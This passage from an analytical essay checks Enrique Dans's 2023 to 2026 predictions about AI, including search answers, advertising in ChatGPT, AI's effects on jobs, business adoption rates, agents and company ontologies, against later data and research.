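His disappointment suggests that he had asked for too little in 2023. When a search engine summarises results, it chooses between sources before offering the links, a choice that old results pages left to the reader. An answer can therefore shape what the reader believes even if it is fully traceable.

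But Dans had stopped trusting Google well before its AI answers. In October 2023, after revelations in the antitrust case against the company, he called its conduct a total breach of trust. In *El poder corrompe… tambien a Google* (Dans, 2023), he promised to try every alternative he could and said he would never look at Google's results the same way again. If he was right in 2023, the search engine had lost its neutrality at least two and a half years before the "day" in his later title.

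### How OpenAI lost his goodwill

In 2023 Dans treated OpenAI as a daring newcomer, but he grew more critical of it as the company moved towards advertising and more intimate uses.

Dans (2025) attacked advertising in chatbots before OpenAI adopted it. *La IA prostituida* called advertising a damned plague and predicted that it would take over chatbots as it had taken over email, the web and social networks. He still regarded hallucinations as mainly the user's problem, because someone who accepts an answer without question is misusing the tool. He thought paid recommendations were different because the model's owner would intend its answers to mislead people. The column criticised Perplexity and Meta by name but not OpenAI. Dans hoped that the best models would end up as open source, maintained by a community with no need to sell itself to the highest bidder.

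The distinction is a good one because a user can catch an invented fact by checking it, but a paid recommendation may be accurate and still leave out a better product.

In *La nueva guerra no es por los clics* (Invertia, November 2025), he argued that companies were now fighting for long conversations rather than clicks. They wanted to become a habit. He warned that once an assistant is part of someone's routine, it stops being optional and starts to condition them, turning from a tool into a companion, a confidant and even an adviser.

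OpenAI soon gave him two examples. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical data and wellness apps and then ask about test results or prepare for an appointment. La Nación (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had worked on the service with doctors for more than two years and meant it to support medical care, not replace it. TabletZona's *ChatGPT Health* reports that OpenAI also promised encryption, said it would not train its main models on the health data, and left the European Economic Area out of the launch.

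Dans asked in his title whether ChatGPT could be your doctor, and described "access to medical data" that "disguises itself as a service to the patient". He was accusing OpenAI of offering the service to get the data. But a service can give OpenAI valuable data and still help a patient understand a blood test, so wanting the data doesn't make the service a disguise.

The same month, OpenAI announced that it would put ads in ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and never sell users' data to advertisers. Dans (2026), in *From Confidant to Sales Rep*, replied that other companies had started with the same good intentions. He thought the question was whether users would believe the promises, since people had shared medical worries and personal confessions with ChatGPT. He expected more resistance in Europe than in the United States, and saw signs that experienced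 users were moving to open-source models or ones they could run themselves.

He cited research in which people often failed to notice advertising in a chatbot's replies, but judged the system less reliable and more manipulative once they knew about it. The research applies less directly to ads that OpenAI labels and keeps separate from the replies. It also fits poorly with his conclusion that the industry's survival depends less on whether chatbots manipulate people than on whether people think they do. That may be true for the companies, but unnoticed manipulation is worse for users, because it gives them no reason to leave.

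In February Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, promised to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude, and advertised the promise during the Super Bowl (Axios, *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT*, 2026). Its four commercials mocked the idea of ads in AI conversations. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" (Ars Technica, *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, 2026). Dans read the public's response as a rejection of the advertising model and thought the campaign might be a turning point in how people saw that model.

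So far, the ads don't seem to have driven users away. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November, and Fry said that the ads had not hurt the product or its use and that most people didn't seem to mind them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and people can keep using something they trust less. But Dans's own examples from 2025 should have made him doubt that users would leave. People complained about advertising in their email, on the web and on social networks, but most of them kept using these services.

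## What he predicted for companies and jobs

Dans wrote in a May 2023 column on the future AI ecosystem that an office worker or manager with well-tuned generative tools could possibly do work that used to take several people. He was describing the thinking of the big technology companies, which had spent months competing to lay off the most workers and "do more with less". He added that this was at least what they wanted to believe, and that it remained to be seen whether they were right.

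The forecast is hard to judge because he expressed doubt about it as he made it. Early evidence supported the doubt. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users an average of about 3% of their working time, a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, but had almost no effect on pay or hours. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about newer tools that can finish a whole task.

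### Office jobs before manual ones

In June 2023, Dans (2023) wrote in *De los algoritmos a los robots* that generative AI had upset the usual expectation that machines would first take the dull, dangerous, dirty and demeaning jobs. Office and creative jobs now seemed more exposed. He saw a touch of social justice in this, since the better-paid people who work in front of screens would suffer first.

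His evidence was that technology companies and others had laid off tens of thousands of people since the new algorithms appeared. That is weak evidence, because the layoffs had started earlier. Meta, for example, announced 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT came out.

Research on occupations' exposure to AI supports him better. Funcas' *Inteligencia artificial y mercado de trabajo en España* (2026) describes an index that links ten AI capabilities, such as language modelling and image generation, to the abilities each occupation requires. Occupations with higher pay and more education score higher. Exposure doesn't necessarily mean job loss, though, since a lawyer whose software drafts contracts might lose work or take on more clients.

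The strongest evidence on actual jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used monthly records up to July 2025 from ADP, an American payroll company, covering millions of workers. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, even when the researchers controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate work rather than to help them do it.

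Payroll records don't show who used AI, and young programmers were also looking for work just as a hiring boom ended. But the pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms. The Danish and American results can both be true if companies hire fewer beginners but keep the staff they have, rather than making the layoffs Dans had in mind.

Spain has lost jobs in some of the most exposed industries. Doménech (2026), in *IA y empleo, ¿señales tempranas de ajuste?*, reported that programming and IT consulting had lost 23,400 workers in a year and telecommunications 11,800. Together with information services, these industries lost 6.4% of their jobs while the country as a whole kept adding them. Telecommunications companies were cutting staff long before ChatGPT, so the programming figure is more informative. Dans looks right so far about the order of exposure.

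### The new word processor

At the end of August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies. In *Algoritmos generativos*, Dans (2023) wrote that generative AI seemed to be becoming the new word processor or spreadsheet. Companies were using it to write emails, essays and code, and to get information. He thought it wrote better than most workers, which was especially useful to people who had to write in a foreign language.

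The share of EU businesses using some form of AI barely rose before his column, from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. It more than doubled in the two years after the column, reaching 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

The national figures for 2026 are higher again. In Spain, 33.6% of companies with at least ten employees used AI in the first quarter, according to the *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026) from the national statistics institute, INE. INE's figure a year earlier was 21.1%, but it has since changed how it classifies industries, so the two may not be exactly comparable. In Germany, the share rose from 26% to 37% over the same period, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

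These figures cover any kind of AI, and a company with one small project counts as much as one that uses AI everywhere. In 2025, only about 9% of EU businesses used AI to generate text, speech or code, the use closest to what Dans had in mind. In Spain, AI use is highest in services, at 38.2%, compared with 22.6% in construction. About two-thirds of Spanish companies with ten or more employees still reported using no AI in early 2026, which is probably a much larger share than those without a word processor.

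Company figures may miss staff who use a chatbot on their own initiative. In Spain, 54.8% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, up 16.9 points from 2025, according to INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026). Much of that use is personal. Across the EU, about a fifth of people aged 25 to 64 use it for work, according to data.europa.eu. Dans was right that use would grow, but generative AI is not yet as ordinary as a spreadsheet.

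He also asked in August 2023 whether companies would become more productive or end up with employees who could do nothing without the tool. He used the calculator comparison here too, saying that nobody wants staff who have forgotten how to add. He said the answer depended on where use ends and abuse begins, but didn't say where that was. The question is a sensible one for a manager, but he made no prediction here that can be checked.

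By April 2026 Dans was worried about pressure from employers. In *La nueva obediencia digital*, Dans (2026) wrote that in many technology companies, especially American ones, using AI was going from optional to tacitly or explicitly required. This also affects how to interpret the adoption figures, because people who are required to use a tool don't necessarily find it useful.

### Robots

Dans never thought manual workers were safe. In the June 2023 column, he said their turn was only a question of time and pointed to Proteus, an Amazon warehouse robot that can recognise people in its path and go round them or ask them to move. Earlier robots had to work in areas closed to people.

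In *La transformación que viene es la que cuenta* ("The transformation that's coming is the one that counts"), published on 13 December 2023, Dans (2023) argued that older robots automated a task for a fixed set of situations, but generative AI could let robots interpret their surroundings and adapt to them. He thought the replacement of office workers would be nothing compared with the later replacement of manual workers, because there are many more manual workers and they are harder to retrain for other jobs. He also thought this would force societies to rethink what work is.

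His reasons explain why the change would be large if it came, but they don't show that it will come soon. He said only that it would happen "sooner rather than later" and that nothing could stop it, and he usually argues from inevitability in this way. He also wrote that Elon Musk's predictions tend to come true, though later than Musk says. By that standard, no missed deadline can count against a forecast, so his own forecast is too vague to check.

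One of his examples suggests a reason for delay. He had noted in June that Amazon would not automate its warehouse at San Fernando de Henares, near Madrid, because the warehouse worked well with people and the company said automation would mean rebuilding it from scratch. Somebody has to build, pay for and install every robot, which takes longer than updating a chatbot for millions of users at once.

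### Why he told companies to think small

Two weeks later, Dans (2023) warned companies in *Inteligencia artificial*, a column whose subtitle tells readers to think small, that a public chatbot could reveal their secrets. He said the chatbot learns constantly from its users, so an employee's question and its answer may become part of what it learns and later turn up in a reply to somebody else. He added that people could contaminate a model in the same way, for instance by repeating in thousands of questions that a certain company was the best in its industry.

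The risk is real, but a leak takes more steps than he described. A model's weights do not change while people chat with it. A secret can leak this way only if the provider keeps the conversation and trains a later version on it, that version memorises the detail, and another user enters a prompt that brings it out. Dans mentioned a chatbot that had revealed employees' email addresses. That shows that a model can memorise personal data, but the addresses could have come from any of its training text, not just from users' conversations.

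A contract can block the leak at the first step. Dans knew this, because in August he had written that ChatGPT Enterprise kept companies' data private and out of training. In December he wrote that not even OpenAI could give such an assurance. He may have meant only the ordinary version of ChatGPT or stopped believing the promise, but he didn't explain.

He proposed instead that companies train smaller models on their own data and keep them for internal use. He argued that these models would also draw on more detailed information than ChatGPT, which had been trained mostly on generalities from the web. An insurer or a bank could use its years of records to train a model to calculate risk, and a large retailer could train one to predict what its customers will buy. He pointed out that this only works if the company has collected and labelled its data carefully.

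These are good uses of machine learning, but they don't replace a chatbot. A model that estimates the risk of a loan cannot draft a letter to the customer, and banks were building such models long before ChatGPT. Dans also wrote that companies no longer needed to write code to build these models, because they could use point-and-click tools. BigML, a company he has advised, sells such tools, and he should have disclosed that connection to his readers.

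### From models to agents

In November 2024, Dans (2024) predicted in *De modelos a agentes* that attention would move from models to agents. Users ask a chatbot for help at every step, but they hand an agent a task and later check whether it has finished or needs help. For example, a chatbot asked about unpaid invoices might draft a reminder, while an agent could find the overdue accounts, write to each customer and record the replies.

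He thought AI agents would open up the field. Until then companies had followed the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size, its training data and the money spent on training, so only large or well-funded firms could compete. Now, he wrote, the laws seemed to have reached a ceiling, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was reportedly only marginally better than GPT-4 despite far more data. With agents, success would depend on ingenuity or agility, and even companies outside the AI industry could design their own.

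Dans expected the difficulty to push developers towards new methods rather than stop progress. It did lead to new methods, including training in reasoning. His prediction about agents has also held up. A year later he was writing about Microsoft's plan to build them into Windows.

The field opened less than he suggested. A small firm can build an agent, but it usually rents the model from a large company, which can raise the price or launch a competing agent. Companies also remain cautious about letting software act alone. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small and mid-sized companies said they used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps organise and supervise work). Most of those users called their use limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions.

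### "We have been here before"

After two years of warnings about a new model of society, Dans was much calmer in November 2025. In *Cuando el futuro del trabajo se repite* (Dans, 2025), he argued that steam, electricity and the internet had all prompted nearly identical talk about the end of work, and that each had changed many things, but more slowly than people expected. He predicted that in ten years people would probably work much as they do now, with an office, a boss, video meetings, endless email and bureaucracy.

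Unlike most of his forecasts, this one has a date, but it gives no way to measure "much as they do now." A company that kept all its meetings but only half its staff could count for or against it. The historical pattern doesn't settle the question either, because earlier machines took over particular tasks and may be a poor guide to one that can learn many of them.

He also claimed that AI creates as much work as it destroys, because people have to supervise it closely. That doesn't follow, because if one person can check the output of five machines that each replaced a colleague, supervision creates less work than the machines took over.

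His claim that productivity had "barely moved" is easier to test. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a paper for Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found a positive and significant link between AI adoption and labour productivity. Her fixed-effects regression removes lasting differences between the units it compares, such as one country always having been richer than another. The link doesn't prove that AI caused the gains, because businesses that are already improving may also adopt AI sooner. The links were clearest for image recognition and process automation, which need not involve a chatbot. Her result is evidence against a sweeping version of his claim, but it provides little evidence about the summaries, emails and presentations he was discussing.

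Dans soon moved away from his earlier reassurance. In January 2026, in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo* (Dans, 2026), he criticised both the headlines about millions of lost jobs and the soothing message that technology always ends up creating new ones. He now expected something much more uncomfortable. In February, in *La IA no viene a liberarte* ("AI isn't coming to free you") (Dans, 2026), he wrote that AI was coming to intensify the working day and turn workers into its teachers. This fear could come true even if the number of jobs stayed the same.

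In July he wrote that AI doesn't fire anyone, but idiots with spreadsheets do (*La inteligencia artificial no despide a nadie*, Dans, 2026). He described executives who watch a brilliant demonstration and then go through the organisation chart picking people to fire, and called this ordinary cost-cutting in futuristic language. His example was Ford, which had to rehire hundreds of veteran engineers after relying too much on automated systems to solve quality problems.

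Ford overestimated its software, but not every job cut is a mistake of this kind. By April 2026, Spanish companies had cited the introduction of AI in ten collective dismissals affecting 6,700 workers, and some of those companies may manage well without them. A manager always makes the decision, even when AI makes it profitable. Companies can also cut jobs without firing anyone if they stop hiring graduates.

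### When every company can buy the same model

In September 2026, Dans returned to what companies should do with AI in *Cuando todos tienen la misma inteligencia artificial* (Dans, 2026). He compared the model to the microprocessor in a computer, which is important but only one part, and perhaps not the strategic one. Companies can send simple questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, and can replace either when they find a better offer. Rivals can buy the same models, so the models give no lasting advantage. Dans argued that the advantage comes from two things rivals can't buy: the company's own context, such as its documents, rules and history, and what it learns from the results of its decisions.

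This keeps the best part of his 2023 advice, that a company should use its own data. But he no longer recommended starting with a home-made model. He now thought it impossible and uneconomic for anyone outside the AI industry to produce the general intelligence, though he still saw a place for small models in specialised tasks.

The same month, *La inteligencia artificial no puede optimizar lo que no entiende* (Dans, 2026) explained that most companies could not yet benefit from AI because it cannot properly optimise what it cannot represent. An LLM may contain a great deal of general management knowledge but nothing about a particular company's customers, exceptions or tolerance for risk. Giving it more documents adds information to consider but not an understanding of how the organisation works. The company first needs an ontology, which Dans described as the company's nouns, verbs and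 rules.

In his example of a customer service department, the nouns would include customers, contracts, calls and operators, with links recording which customer holds which contract and who answered which call. The verbs would be the actions the company can take, such as transferring a call, offering a refund or changing the target for call length. A rule might say that an operator needs a supervisor's approval for any refund above €50. With this information, software can identify what exists and which actions are allowed.

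Dans wanted AI to use a world model of the company to judge whether shorter calls are a good idea. He pointed out that making operators shorten calls cuts costs but tends to make more customers leave. For example, if a company takes 10,000 calls a month at €0.50 a minute, cutting each call from eight minutes to six would save €10,000. If the hurry drove away 50 customers worth €300 each, the company would lose €15,000, for a net loss of €5,000. A system that represents only the cost of calls would still recommend shortening them.

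Past records could also mislead it. Customers with serious problems tend to have long calls and to leave, so long calls may look like the reason they leave. The company could test this by setting a shorter call target for a random half of its operators and comparing how many customers each half loses. Dans was right that such decisions require causal reasoning, and recording the results would give the company the kind of learning he thinks competitors can't buy.

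Dans acknowledged that building an ontology, a map of the whole company, by hand is expensive and laborious, and that Palantir, an American software company, sends its own engineers to its customers to do it. Many useful jobs don't need one, such as translating a manual or finding a mistake in a program. AI may also get better at deriving ontologies from a company's documents and software, which would make them cheaper and perhaps no longer much of an advantage. His claim is nearly impossible to refute as a general law, because he can blame any failure on a poor ontology. A company can still test it on a single department by comparing the decisions of a system that has an ontology with those of one that has only the documents.
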